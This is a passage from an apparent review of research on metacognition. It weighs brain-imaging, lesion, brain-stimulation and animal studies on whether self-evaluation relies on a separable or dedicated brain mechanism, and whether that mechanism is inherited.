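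Volunteers with higher scores tended to have more grey matter, the tissue that contains nerve cell bodies, in the right anterior prefrontal cortex. Grey matter volume in that region did not correlate with how well volunteers did the task or how confident they were in general. Those with higher scores also tended to have less grey matter in part of the left temporal lobe, a result that has attracted less attention.

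Fleming, Weil and colleagues acknowledged that a correlation cannot show cause, and that the difference might be innate or come from experience. They still thought their finding was consistent with natural selection having favoured metacognition, because this part of the cortex evolved recently. That is very weak evidence for an inherited design, since recently evolved cortex can acquire its functions through learning like any other cortex.

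Several later studies also linked the volume of the right anterior prefrontal cortex to metacognitive sensitivity, according to Allen, Glen and colleagues (2017) in *Metacognitive ability correlates with hippocampal and prefrontal microstructure*. To investigate what explained the link, they scanned 48 people with a method sensitive to myelin, the fatty sheath around nerve fibres. They searched small spheres centred on locations reported in earlier studies, and found more signs of myelin in the right frontal lobe of people who judged their answers well.

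This result matches the earlier findings only loosely, though Allen and colleagues describe it as extending them. The peak of their effect was about 28 millimetres from the peak in the 2010 study. It fell inside a sphere they had centred on the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which is further back, on the upper outer side of the frontal lobe. When they searched the whole brain instead, the most striking result was in the left hippocampus, which is important for memory. People with better self-evaluation showed fewer signs of myelin there.

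Other structural studies give mixed results. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Individual Differences in the Accuracy of Judgments of Learning*, linked the left insula, a fold of cortex beneath the side of the brain, to people's ability to predict what they would remember. The 2023 review *Metacognitive sensitivity and symptoms of mental disorder* reports that less grey matter in the anterior prefrontal cortex was associated with poorer self-evaluation in people with substance use disorder, but that a study of psychosis found no such link. *Theory of Mind and Its Elusive Structural Substrate* failed to replicate a link between brain structure and mindreading, and points out that links between brain structure and behaviour are hard to replicate in general. The structural evidence therefore justifies little more than examining the anterior prefrontal cortex more closely.

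### Activity that follows confidence

Vaccaro and Fleming (2018), in *Thinking about thinking*, combined 47 imaging studies of people judging their own memory or decisions, with 2,215 participants in total. They tested where the 739 brain locations reported in these studies clustered more tightly than chance would predict.

They found eight clusters. One was in the medial frontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, and included part of the anterior cingulate. The others were in the left and right insula, the left and right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the lower medial frontal cortex, the ventral striatum (a deep structure involved in reward) and the precuneus (on the inner surface of the parietal lobe). Most of this pattern came from 36 studies looking for activity that rose or fell with people's confidence.

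The listed regions don't seem to be dedicated to self-evaluation. The insula and medial frontal cortex also respond to errors, and much of the network helps to control behaviour in many kinds of task. Vaccaro and Fleming could not rule out that some regions were responding to a trial's difficulty or the time people took over it, rather than to confidence.

A region can also follow people's confidence without making it accurate. Ben's brain must differ in some way between trials when he says "sure" and trials when he says "unsure", even though his ratings carry no information about whether he is right. The more relevant comparison is between people with high and low metacognitive sensitivity. Only 11 of the studies reported on this, and their results did not cluster reliably anywhere. A meta-analysis of this kind normally needs 17 to 20 experiments, so this one may have missed a real effect.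 With a more lenient statistical threshold, a right anterior prefrontal region appeared, but it was not one of the regions that followed confidence. Vaccaro and Fleming suggested that it might help turn an internal feeling of confidence into a report or an action.

The 2020 study *Segregated Co-activation Patterns in the Emergence of Decision Confidence During Visual Perception* did not settle whether any brain region is dedicated to self-evaluation. In that study, people with higher M-ratios showed a stronger link between their confidence and activity in a region that helps control eye movements, in the putamen and thalamus (structures deep in the brain), and in part of the cortex that deals with touch.

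Different kinds of self-evaluation may also use different regions. *The neural basis of metacognitive ability*, a 2012 review by Fleming and Dolan, concluded that judging a past answer depends on the lateral prefrontal cortex, while predicting one's future performance may depend on the medial prefrontal cortex. The meta-analysis only partly supported this. Studies of predictions about memory did find activity in the medial frontal cortex, but also in the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and right insula. Studies of confidence in past memories found activity in the left inferior frontal cortex and the parahippocampal cortex, which is next to the hippocampus.

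Vaccaro and Fleming also compared their map with one from studies of mindreading. The maps overlapped in the lower medial frontal cortex and in a patch further up, but hardly anywhere else. The overlap gives some support to the view that people judge their own thoughts partly by turning mindreading on themselves. However, the two sets of studies used very different tasks, such as judging another person's intentions and judging one's own eyesight.

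### One signal or several?

If a single region evaluated thoughts of every kind, it should represent confidence in much the same way whatever the person was thinking about. Morales, Lau and Fleming (2018) tested this with 24 people in *Domain-General and Domain-Specific Patterns of Activity Supporting Metacognition in Human Prefrontal Cortex*. Participants chose the brighter of two words or shapes in one task, and the one they had just studied in the other. Average accuracy was almost the same, at 77% and 78%. In half of the blocks, people rated their confidence after each answer, and in the other half they pressed whichever number the computer highlighted. This let the researchers separate self-evaluation from pressing buttons.

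The researchers trained a computer program to tell high confidence from low confidence using the pattern of activity in a brain region, then tested it on more trials of the same task or on the other task. In the medial frontal cortex and precuneus, a program trained on one task worked above chance on the other, so these regions carry a confidence signal that the two tasks share. In the right anterior prefrontal cortex, the program was right 62% of the time within a task, against 50% for guessing, but it did not work reliably when tested on the other task.

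The right anterior prefrontal cortex therefore seems to represent confidence about perception and confidence about memory differently. Morales and colleagues offered two explanations that fit the results equally well. The region might label a general confidence signal with the task it refers to, or it might estimate confidence for the current task and pass the result to the medial regions.

A further analysis bears on whether there is a separate mechanism for self-evaluation. In the medial frontal cortex, patterns that distinguished high from low confidence also distinguished right from wrong answers on trials where participants did not rate their confidence. This would be expected if the region represents how well the decision is going. In the precuneus, the confidence patterns did not predict right and wrong answers, which suggests they represent something other than the decision. However,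 these differences were small, and the researchers did not correct this analysis for the number of regions they tested.

### Looking at a problem twice

In *The neural system of metacognition accompanying decision-making in the prefrontal cortex*, Qiu, Su and colleagues (2018) tried to separate deciding from evaluating by having people make the same decision twice. In their main experiment, 21 people saw a Sudoku problem or a cloud of moving dots for two seconds, chose one of four answers and rated their confidence. They then saw the same problem for four seconds, answered again and gave a new confidence rating. The researchers kept the problems hard enough that only about half of the first answers were right.

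They reasoned that if one system both decides and evaluates, it should behave the same way during both decisions, whereas a separate evaluator should be more active during the second, when there was an answer to reconsider. They found much more activity during the second decision in a network that included the frontal pole, the anterior cingulate and the insula. The network was more active when people had been less sure of their first answer, even on trials where that answer was right, and neither difficulty nor response time explained the relationship.

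Three further experiments addressed objections. When a new problem appeared in the second slot, the frontal pole did not respond and the anterior cingulate responded weakly and late. The network was less active when people did not have to decide again. Shortening the second viewing of the dots to two seconds did not change the main result.

Qiu and colleagues concluded that metacognition has its own system in the prefrontal cortex, with the anterior cingulate and insula monitoring uncertainty and the frontal pole controlling attempts to revise the answer. People whose anterior cingulate responded more strongly to uncertainty were better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, with a correlation of 0.79 for Sudoku and 0.55 for the dot task. Greater activity in the frontal pole correlated with a bigger improvement in accuracy on Sudoku (0.69) but a smaller one on the dot task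 (−0.39).

The experiment shows that reconsidering a decision makes different demands on the brain from making it, which is a weaker claim than the conclusion. Someone who gets a second look at a Sudoku problem remembers the first answer, compares it with the alternatives and tries harder. All of this could be ordinary problem-solving. The frontal pole would also be linked to better Sudoku answers if it helped people to solve the puzzle. The results are therefore compatible with a separable mechanism, but they do not show that the network is dedicated to self-evaluation.

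In *Neural Mechanisms Underlying Metacognitive Processes in Sequential Decision-Making*, Nanjo and Aguilar-Lleyda (2026) assigned the regions different roles, based on a newer experiment with a similar design. They scanned 34 people judging which of two circles was larger. After rating their confidence, participants saw the same circles again and could change their minds. They did so on 20.5% of low-confidence trials and 12% of high-confidence trials. The researchers had separated low- from high-confidence trials within each level of difficulty, so harder trials cannot account for the difference.

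In the 32 people with usable scans, activity that rose with initial confidence was mainly in the anterior medial prefrontal cortex. Changes of mind were associated with activity in the anterior cingulate, which Qiu and colleagues had identified as the monitor. A patch of cortex between the two was active in both cases.

The two studies may be compatible. Qiu and colleagues looked for activity that increased with uncertainty, whereas Nanjo and Aguilar-Lleyda looked for activity that increased with confidence. People mostly change their minds when they are unsure, so an anterior cingulate that responds to uncertainty would be active in both experiments. However, Nanjo and Aguilar-Lleyda found that behavioural measures such as second-decision confidence did not fully explain the activity there. Either way, it is too early to name one region as the brain's monitor and another as its controller.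 Both studies concern separable mechanisms, and neither provides much evidence about inherited design because all the participants were adults.

### Damage to the anterior prefrontal cortex

*Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions* (Fleming, Ryu and colleagues, 2014) studied seven patients who had lost part of the anterior prefrontal cortex in operations for tumours or epilepsy, and compared them with 11 patients who had lost part of a temporal lobe and 19 healthy people.

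Participants did two tasks of 200 trials each. In the perception task, they judged which of two briefly displayed circles contained more dots. In the memory task, they studied a list of 50 words and then picked the studied word from each pair they were shown. After each answer, they rated their confidence from one to six.

| | Anterior prefrontal damage (7) | Temporal lobe damage (11) | Healthy (19) |
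|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, perception | 65.9% | 65.6% | 64.6% |
| Average confidence, perception | 3.91 | 3.83 | 4.15 |
| M-ratio, perception | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| M-ratio, memory | 1.04 | 0.92 | 1.09 |

The frontal patients needed about the same difference between the circles as the healthy group to reach the same accuracy (3.7 dots on average, against 3.5), which suggests they could see about as well. The matching percentages alone do not show this, because the computer adjusted the number of dots to keep accuracy level. The frontal patients were also about as confident overall, but their confidence was much less closely related to whether they were right.

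The claim of a separable mechanism predicts this pattern, which is the best single piece of evidence for that claim in humans. But a very modest mechanism could also explain it. Fleming, Ryu and colleagues suggest that the anterior prefrontal cortex might keep people's standards for "sure" and "unsure" steady from one trial to the next. If so, the damage would have made the boundaries in Shekhar and Rahnev's model less steady, and the patients need not have lost any system that examines decisions.

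The case for a dedicated region is weaker. The patients' M-ratio for memory was normal, so the damaged area cannot be necessary for self-evaluation in general. It might be dedicated to evaluating perception, and memory judgements might rely more on the precuneus, as Morales and colleagues propose. Fleming, Ryu and colleagues also cite a study in which damage to the parietal lobe altered people's confidence in their memories without impairing their memory performance.

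However, the contrast between perception and memory may simply reflect a difference in difficulty. If judging perception is harder than judging memory, mild damage to one shared system might show up only in judgements of perception. The researchers considered this unlikely because both tasks required the same kind of rating. But even healthy people had a lower M-ratio for perception than for memory, as did the volunteers tested by Morales and colleagues. To rule this explanation out, researchers would need to find patients whose brain damage impaired judgements of memory but not of perception.

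Seven patients is also a very small group. The evidence from them depends partly on the comparison with the temporal lobe patients, since any brain operation might affect self-evaluation, and the result of that comparison was borderline, with a p-value of 0.059 on one test and 0.044 on another. The seven patients' injuries also extended beyond the anterior prefrontal cortex, in several cases into the white matter that connects it to other regions. The groups did not differ significantly on tests of working memory, mental speed or switching attention, but with seven patients, these tests could have detected only large differences.

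### Stimulating the frontal lobes

Researchers who stimulate healthy brains can choose the location and compare the same person with and without stimulation. In the first prominent study of this kind, Rounis and colleagues (2010) applied rapid bursts of magnetic pulses to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and found that metacognitive sensitivity in a visual task fell while performance stayed the same. Fleming, Weil and colleagues cited this result as support for the region's role in self-evaluation. *The neurological implications of metacognition*, a 2026 review, still describes disruption of the lateral prefrontal cortex as impairing metacognition without affecting task performance.

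Bor and colleagues tried to repeat the experiment in 2017 and found no such effect, whether they compared different groups or tested the same people more than once. They had excluded participants whose responses they thought unsuitable for signal detection analysis. When they included these participants, sensitivity appeared to fall, but they regarded that result as invalid.

Ruby, Maniscalco and Peters replied in 2018 that the problem was the exclusions. They used simulations to argue that keeping the excluded participants would not have created false effects, and that removing them made a true effect harder to find. The original result therefore remains neither confirmed nor refuted. Even if it is right, it supports only a separable mechanism for self-evaluation, not a region dedicated to it, because the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex contributes to many kinds of demanding thought.

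Shekhar and Rahnev reported in 2018 that magnetic pulses to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex lowered people's confidence, and that pulses to the anterior prefrontal cortex improved their metacognitive sensitivity, but only in the later part of the experiment. The improvement is surprising if the pulses disrupt the region and the region's function is to make confidence accurate. Shekhar and Rahnev suggested that the dorsolateral area reads the strength of the evidence and the anterior area combines it with other information. If some of that information is irrelevant to the task, disrupting the anterior area could make confidence more accurate.

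More recent experiments have mostly passed weak electric currents through the scalp. In *Frontopolar Cortex Interacts With Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex to Causally Guide Metacognition*, Kapetaniou, Moisa and colleagues (2025) applied an alternating current over the frontal pole while 39 people chose between a small sum of money now and a larger one later. Participants then rated their confidence that they had made the best choice. The current made these ratings less accurate and weakened the link between activity in the frontal pole and activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex.

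That fits the idea that the frontal pole reads information about a decision from other regions. But the researchers had predicted that stimulation at one of the frequencies they used would make confidence more accurate. The study also tested a different ability from recognising that one has miscounted some dots. A choice between sums of money has no objectively right answer, so accuracy meant how well people's confidence reflected the strength of their preferences.

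In *Brain stimulation over dorsomedial prefrontal cortex causally affects metacognitive bias*, Mattes and Soutschek (2025) aimed a steady current at the upper patch where Vaccaro and Fleming had found overlap between metacognition and mindreading. Their 35 volunteers became less confident about which circle contained more dots, but their accuracy, speed, metacognitive sensitivity and M-ratios did not change significantly. Each person did only 96 trials with the current on and 96 with it off, so the study could have missed a moderate change in M-ratio.

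Both experiments also tested mindreading by asking participants where another person would wrongly believe a ball to be. Stimulation had no detectable effect on this in either study. The results count somewhat against the mindreading view, at least for these two areas. However, the ball was hidden under one of only two hats, which is an easy problem for an adult, so a small loss of ability might not show.

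Metacognitive sensitivity has also changed after stimulation of another region, the part of the frontal lobe above the eyes. In *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation over the Orbitofrontal Cortex Enhances Self-Reported Confidence* (Saccenti, Moro and colleagues, 2025), people became more confident in a perceptual task after this stimulation, but their sensitivity fell.

*Prior Expectations Bias Confidence Judgments Through Parietal Alpha‐Band Modulation* (2026) reports an experiment in which 44 people received magnetic pulses to the right parietal cortex and another 44 received a sham treatment. The real pulses reduced how much a cue about what to expect shifted people's confidence, but did not change their sensitivity.

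### What the causal evidence supports

The table sets out how damage or stimulation at each site affected self-evaluation.

| Site | Study | Metacognitive sensitivity | General confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anterior prefrontal, damage | Fleming, Ryu and colleagues | Lower for perception, normal for memory | No clear change |
| Anterior prefrontal, magnetic pulses | Shekhar and Rahnev, 2018 | Higher, late in the experiment | No clear change |
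| Frontal pole, alternating current | Kapetaniou and colleagues | Lower for choices about money | Not the main measure |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal, magnetic pulses | Rounis and colleagues; Bor and colleagues | Lower in the first study, disputed in the second | Not the main measure |
| Dorsomedial prefrontal, steady current | Mattes and Soutschek | No clear change | Lower |
| Orbitofrontal, steady current | Saccenti and colleagues | Lower | Higher |
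| Right parietal, magnetic pulses | *Prior Expectations Bias Confidence Judgments* | No clear change | Less influenced by expectations |

These studies make a separable mechanism likely. Damage to the anterior prefrontal cortex reduced sensitivity in people who still did the task normally, and stimulation of the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex altered confidence without affecting accuracy or speed. Both results would be hard to explain if confidence were a direct readout of the evidence behind the answer. These results don't show how complex the mechanism is. A step that turns evidence into a rating, and can become noisier or more cautious, would be enough to explain them.

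No region yet meets the standard for dedicated tissue set by the reading area, which responds selectively to written words and where damage selectively impairs reading. The right anterior prefrontal cortex comes closest, since its activity carries information about confidence and damage there can impair self-evaluation. But the damage left judgements about memory intact, and interfering with the region worsened self-evaluation in some experiments and improved it in another. Effects at several other sites suggest that confidence depends on a network, parts of which also have other functions.

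To show convincingly that a region is dedicated to self-evaluation, researchers would need to study many more patients with damage at the same site and test them on other abilities that are just as demanding as judging their own answers. Even that would not settle whether the region's role is inherited, because it could have acquired that role through experience, as happens when people learn to read.

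## What do other animals show about where the ability came from?

If other animals can judge their own decisions, the ability does not depend on language or teaching, and humans may have inherited some of it from distant ancestors. But most of the animals studied have had long training, so researchers have to rule out the possibility that they have only learned habits that earn food.

### Tests without words

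Scientific American's *Can Animals or Computers Have Metacognition* describes a pioneering experiment with a dolphin named Natua. The psychologist David Smith trained Natua to swim to one lever for a high-pitched sound and to another for a low-pitched one, rewarding each correct answer with a fish. Smith then added a third lever, which brought up an easier trial. Natua learned to press it only when the sounds were hard to tell apart. The longer he wavered between the first two levers, the more likely he was to choose the third.

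Hampton (2001) similarly let two rhesus monkeys skip a memory test. Each monkey saw a picture, which then disappeared, and after a delay chose whether to take the test or skip it. A right answer earned a peanut and a wrong one earned nothing, while skipping always earned a less appealing food pellet. On some trials the monkeys had to take the test. They did better on the tests they had chosen than on the ones they had to take, and they skipped more often when Hampton had not shown them a picture.

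In both experiments, an animal that opts out never gives an answer. In *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*, Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014) see this as a serious weakness, since the animal may have opted out only because its attention or motivation had dipped. They prefer tests that collect both a choice and a measure of confidence in it on the same trial. For example, a monkey can answer and then choose between a small, certain treat and a bet that wins a large treat if its answer was right and nothing if it was wrong. A rat can show its confidence by how long it waits for a reward that may never come.

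### Have the animals just learned what pays?

Natua's behaviour has a simpler explanation. Suppose that pressing either of the first two levers after a sound of middling pitch earns Natua a fish half the time, and that his responses to clear sounds earn one 95% of the time. The third lever always leads to a fish but takes longer, so that fish is worth about 70% of an immediate one. A dolphin that has learned these averages will press the third lever for middling sounds and ignore it for clear ones, without needing to assess its own uncertainty. It might also waver over the middling sounds, because the first two levers are equally attractive.

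Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals*, tried to rule this out by separating the answers from their rewards. Humans and monkeys received feedback only after completing a whole block of trials, and in a rearranged order. Both species still declined the hardest trials, even when they moved to a new task. But Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals*, showed that a simple model of reinforcement learning, in which rewards and penalties gradually change the value of each response, could reproduce the main findings without monitoring decisions.

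Hampton's result is harder to explain this way. The picture had gone by the time the monkeys chose, so they could not have been reacting to something on the screen. They were presumably using something internal, such as the strength of the memory. But a first-order model could still explain this if memory strength replaced the strength of visual evidence.

Another objection is that an animal may opt out of a test only because it has no strong urge to do anything else. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, call this response competition. One remedy is to offer the bet before or after the test, so that it does not compete with the answer. Apes and macaques still bet sensibly then.

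Great apes have also passed a test that needs little training. An experimenter hides food in one of several opaque tubes, sometimes in full view and sometimes behind a screen, and the ape can bend down to look through the tubes before choosing one. Chimpanzees, bonobos, orangutans and gorillas all look more often when they have not seen where the food went. When looking takes more effort, they look less often if they saw the food being hidden, but keep looking if they did not. An ape that just searched until it saw food would have no reason to treat the two cases differently.

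Response competition also predicts that an ape that knows where the food is should look less and grab it faster when the food is better. In the one published test in great apes, the apes instead looked unnecessarily more often when the food was better. Subias and colleagues are cautious about this result because apes may simply enjoy looking at better food.

A version of this test with wild monkeys gave less uniform results. In *Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques* (2024), nine monkeys behaved as if they knew when they needed to look. Five of them looked less often when looking took more effort and they already knew where the food was, although the difference was statistically significant in only three. All five kept looking when they needed the information.

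Subias and colleagues report a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor some of their own thinking, and that simple associative learning does not fully explain their behaviour. The evidence on capuchin monkeys is mixed. Subias and colleagues also note that humans may rely on external cues when they judge themselves, so an animal's use of cues does not necessarily mean it lacks metacognition.

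Some philosophers accept the behaviour but dispute what it means. Carruthers and his co-authors argue that animals may be weighing the risks of a choice, or reacting to anxiety or curiosity, without representing their own minds. The psychologist Josef Perner similarly distinguishes being uncertain from knowing that one is uncertain. None of the tests above can show whether an animal represents its own uncertainty or is merely uncertain. But an inherited feeling of unease that reliably followed weak evidence would still matter to the question of inherited design, because an animal could build on it when learning which of its decisions to trust.

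### Rats that wait

In Lak and colleagues' experiment, ten rats sniffed a mixture of two odours and went left or right to indicate which was stronger. If a rat chose correctly, water usually arrived after 0.5 to 8 seconds. If it chose wrongly, nothing happened, and the rat eventually left to start another trial. The researchers also withheld the water on a small share of correct trials to measure how long a rat would wait after a correct choice.

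A rat in this position should become less hopeful as time passes, because the water would probably have come by now if its choice had been correct. Lak and colleagues worked out that it should give up after

t = τ × ln[C/(1 − C) × (1 − kτ)/(kτ)]

where C is its confidence when it starts waiting, τ sets the typical delay (1.5 seconds here) and k is the rate at which it could earn rewards by moving on. If k is 0.1 rewards per second, a rat that is 90% confident should wait 5.9 seconds, and one that is 60% confident should leave after 3.2.

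The rats' behaviour closely matched the model. For a given mixture, they were right more often on trials when they waited longer. As the mixtures became easier, they waited longer after right choices and gave up sooner after wrong ones. Fleming and Daw produced the same pattern with a first-order model, and Lak and colleagues' own model also calculates confidence directly from the evidence behind the choice. The waiting times therefore show that rats can usefully estimate whether they are right, but not that a separate process produces the estimate.

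Evidence for a separable mechanism comes from experiments that interfere with the brain. Kepecs and colleagues reported in 2008 that some neurons in the rat orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobe above the eyes, signal how confident the animal is in its choice. Lak and colleagues later used a drug to silence this region in four rats. The rats chose the correct side as often as before, and their average waiting time did not change. But they waited less after right choices and longer after wrong ones, so their waiting times became a poorer guide to whether they were right. In the terms used for people, their metacognitive sensitivity fell while their accuracy and bias stayed the same.

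Four rats is a small sample, but all four showed this effect. In five other rats, the tubes for the drug missed the target. In three of these, the drug went in too far to the side and had no detectable effect. In the other two, it also reached a part of the brain that processes smell, and the rats became worse at telling the odours apart. This makes it unlikely that an injection anywhere in the frontal lobe would have disturbed the waiting.

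*Behavior- and Modality-General Representation of Confidence in Orbitofrontal Cortex* (Masset, Ott and colleagues, 2020) then reported single neurons in that region that signalled confidence whether the rat had judged a smell or a sound. The activity of these neurons predicted how long the rat would wait and how it would adjust its choices on later trials. This signal is more general than the one Morales and colleagues found in the human right anterior prefrontal cortex, where patterns for perception and memory differed.

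However, the orbitofrontal cortex is not dedicated to its general confidence signal. It also helps animals to predict rewards and to change course when a reward loses its value. Lak and colleagues think that other regions probably compute confidence along with the choice and pass it on to the orbitofrontal cortex, which uses it to predict whether the reward will come. On this account, rats judge their decisions as part of a broader ability to anticipate what will happen next. Scientific American notes that rats have no anterior prefrontal cortex, so they judge their decisions without one.

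### Monkeys that bet on their memories

Silencing parts of a monkey's frontal lobes can impair its judgements about its memory without impairing the memory itself. Miyamoto, Osada and colleagues (2017), in *Causal neural network of metamemory for retrospection in primates*, showed macaques a series of pictures, asked them whether a further picture had been in the series, and then let them bet on their answer. The researchers scanned the whole brain for activity related to good betting. They found it in area 9, high on the frontal lobe, when the monkeys bet on an older memory, and further back, in area 6, when they bet on the last picture they had seen.

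Temporarily silencing area 9 made the monkeys worse at betting on older memories, and silencing area 6 made them worse at betting on recent ones. Neither intervention affected how well they recognised the pictures. Each disrupted a different ability (a double dissociation), so a difference in difficulty cannot explain this result, though it might explain the result of the human lesion study.

A 2018 study by the same group examined how the monkeys judged pictures they had never seen. To be sure that something is new, an animal has to search its memory and notice that it finds nothing. Neuroscience News' *Cognitive Neuroscience and the Awareness of Ignorance* reports that these judgements involved the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain. When the researchers silenced it, the monkeys became worse at betting on whether a picture was new. They were no worse at betting on pictures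 they had seen, and they recognised pictures as well as before. So monkeys do have a frontal pole, and at least part of it contributes to self-evaluation.

The first author, Kentaro Miyamoto, told the University of Tokyo that it was surprising to find "a neural circuit specializing in metamemory" in animals without language. The results show separable mechanisms, but comparing betting with recognising is not enough to show that any brain tissue is dedicated to metamemory.

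Another monkey experiment addresses the objection that animals only learn cues. In *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* (2022), monkeys showed confidence by how long they waited, as Lak's rats did. Their waiting times were normally unrelated to how quickly they had answered, although they could have used speed as a cue by waiting longer after quick answers. When the researchers disrupted area 46d, on the upper outer side of the frontal lobe, waiting time became linked to speed. The monkeys apparently turned to this outward cue when they lost part of a better source of information.

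### Choosing which task to attempt

People also judge themselves in advance, as when a student decides whether to attempt a hard exam question. *Brain activity, disruption and connectivity comparisons identify origins of human metacognition* (Miyamoto, D'Ambrogio and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this in four macaques and 23 people. Each trial began with a choice between two clouds of moving dots.

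| | White cloud | Blue cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Number of dots | Always 100 | 10 to 90 |
| Dots moving in the same direction | 3% to 75% | 100% |
| Chance of answering correctly | Depends on how clear the motion is | Almost certain |
| Chance of reward for a correct answer | Certain | 10% to 90%, shown by the number of dots |

The chosen cloud then moved to the centre of the screen, and the monkey had to indicate whether its dots were drifting left or right. During the first stage, the dots in both clouds drifted downwards, and the computer rotated their direction by 90 degrees one way or the other before the second stage. The monkey could therefore see how hard the white cloud would be, but could not work out the answer early. To earn the most juice, it had to choose the white cloud whenever its chance of answering correctly was higher than the chance of getting juice from the blue cloud.

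The monkeys did roughly this, choosing the white cloud more often when its motion was clearer and when the blue cloud had fewer dots. But they gave less weight to their own chance of success than to the blue cloud's chance of giving a reward, whereas people weighed the two about equally. One of the four monkeys did not, on average, choose the white cloud more often when its motion was clearer. All four did take their own chance of success into account when the researchers looked only at the easier white clouds, in which at least 25% of the dots moved together.

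A monkey could achieve much of this by learning that choosing clear clouds is often rewarded, which is Le Pelley's objection again. Miyamoto and colleagues therefore compared trials on which the white cloud was equally clear but the blue cloud offered different chances of juice. A monkey that turns down a 90% chance of juice to attempt the white cloud should be unusually confident. If that confidence is justified, it should do better than when it chose an equally clear white cloud over a 30% chance. All four monkeys showed this pattern, as people do.

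The result suggests that the monkeys were estimating how well they would do on each trial. A brief rise in alertness might also explain the result, if it made a monkey both keener to attempt the white cloud and better at it. Miyamoto and colleagues found that a monkey's general willingness to attempt the white cloud in a session did not predict the size of the effect. That makes motivation a less likely explanation, but motivation could still vary between trials.

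Brain scans of three of the monkeys linked the two estimates to different areas. In area 45a, on the lower outer side of the frontal lobe, activity varied with the monkey's chance of answering correctly. In area 47/12o, nearby on the border with the orbitofrontal cortex, it varied with the chance that the blue cloud would bring a reward. Activity related to the monkey's later judgement of the dots' direction was mainly in other areas, including the lateral intraparietal area, where Kiani and Shadlen had recorded.

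The researchers then disrupted each area with focused ultrasound in three monkeys. After they disrupted 47/12o, the blue cloud's chance of giving a reward had less influence on the monkeys' choices. After they disrupted 45a, a higher chance of success made the monkeys less likely to choose a white cloud, and they avoided ones they would probably have judged correctly. Losing the estimate of success may not by itself explain this reversal. Miyamoto and colleagues suggest that without a reliable estimate the monkeys became wary of the white clouds they had previously accepted, and stayed indifferent to the hardest ones. Neither disruption made the monkeys worse at judging the direction of the dots.

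This is good evidence that monkeys have a separable mechanism for estimating their own future performance. In a study of only eight people, magnetic pulses to the anterior lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal pole, had a similar effect on the choice of task and also left the dot judgements intact. It is less clear how far these findings apply to confidence in past answers, which most human studies measure. Miyamoto and colleagues think that judging a past decision may depend more closely on the circuits that made it.

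### Is the human area new?

In the human volunteers, the anterior lateral prefrontal cortex handled both estimates, and no area tracked only the blue cloud's chance of paying. Neubert and colleagues (2014) had earlier compared the connections of the lower outer frontal lobe in 25 people and 25 macaques. They matched 11 human areas to macaque areas with similar connections, but found no match for a twelfth, which lies in this same region, at the side of the frontal pole.

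The 2026 study makes it much less likely that humans evolved a new organ for self-evaluation, which that finding alone might suggest. Miyamoto and colleagues compared resting brain activity in eight macaques and 45 people, using the regions whose activity rises and falls together as a rough guide to how the brain is wired. Neither monkey area 45a nor 47/12o alone closely resembled the human area, but the two monkey patterns combined matched the human one better than 97.8% of shuffled patterns did. The closest match to the combination anywhere in the human brain was in that same human area.

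They propose that part of the tissue corresponding to 47/12o expanded after the human and macaque lineages split about 25 million years ago, and that connections once limited to 45a spread into it. Humans still have both older areas, so the two did not merge. The proposal is consistent with Neubert and colleagues' finding that no single monkey area corresponds to the human one. It also means that the human area may have developed from circuits that do a similar job in monkeys.

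However, the match is based on connections with only eight regions, which the researchers chose because they were active during the task. When they used a broader set of 22 regions, the human area differed from the monkey pair, particularly in its stronger links with the parietal cortex. The link to the inner side of the frontal pole was also strong in people and weak in monkeys. Miyamoto and colleagues suggest that these extra connections give people access to more information about themselves, which might explain why people made better use of their own chances of success.

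Macaques can estimate their own chances without this part of the cortex, which changes the argument that Fleming, Weil and colleagues based on its recent evolution. If selection did act on this region, it probably improved an ability our ancestors already had.

It is harder to say whether that older ability was itself an inherited design. The macaques were adults that had practised the task, so their frontal areas could have acquired these roles through learning, as the reading area does. Miyamoto and colleagues point out that area 45a has direct connections with regions near the eye fields, which help monkeys to make visual decisions. An area with those connections would be well placed to learn how such decisions tend to turn out.

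The rat studies support a similar conclusion. Rats judge their choices with the help of a brain region that predicts rewards in general. What mammals share may be this broader ability to predict outcomes, which becomes more accurate when it accounts for the chance of having made a mistake. The apes that looked into tubes are better evidence for an inherited design than any of the trained monkeys, because the apes knew when to look with hardly any practice at the task. But they had spent years searching for food, and could have learned from that when to look again.

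## How does the brain catch mistakes and reject false ideas?

People who rate their confidence or bet on a memory usually have time to consider their answer, but a typist who notices a wrong key at once has had almost none. People also abandon plans they have only imagined, and know that a tiger they have just pictured is not in the room. At least three brain systems seem to contribute to these abilities. One detects slips, another learns which actions lead to good results, and a third helps to tell real events from imagined ones. All three might be specialised for evaluating thoughts, but each might instead evaluate something simpler, such as a movement or the strength of a signal.

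### The signal that follows a slip

About a tenth of a second after someone makes a slip, electrodes on the scalp pick up a brief negative voltage, called the error-related negativity, over the middle of the frontal lobes. Fu, Sajad and colleagues (2023), in *Neurophysiological mechanisms of error monitoring in human and non-human primates*, report that it appears in both humans and macaques, and after mistakes made with the eyes, hands, feet or voice. It arrives before any outside sign that the answer was wrong, and its timing follows the movement rather than anything on the screen, so the brain must produce it by checking its own activity in some way.

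The signal can also appear after errors that people do not notice, so it is not the same as the feeling of having made a mistake. A positive voltage follows it, and researchers are still working out how the two relate to awareness.

Early studies traced the signal to the anterior cingulate cortex, but scalp recordings cannot pinpoint a signal's source. Recordings from inside the brain point to at least two sources. *Single neuron correlates of error monitoring* reports that error neurons responded first in the pre-supplementary motor area, which lies above the anterior cingulate and helps prepare movements. Those in the anterior cingulate responded about 50 milliseconds later. The anterior cingulate is therefore probably not where the brain first detects a slip.

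### Conflict, disappointment or mismatch

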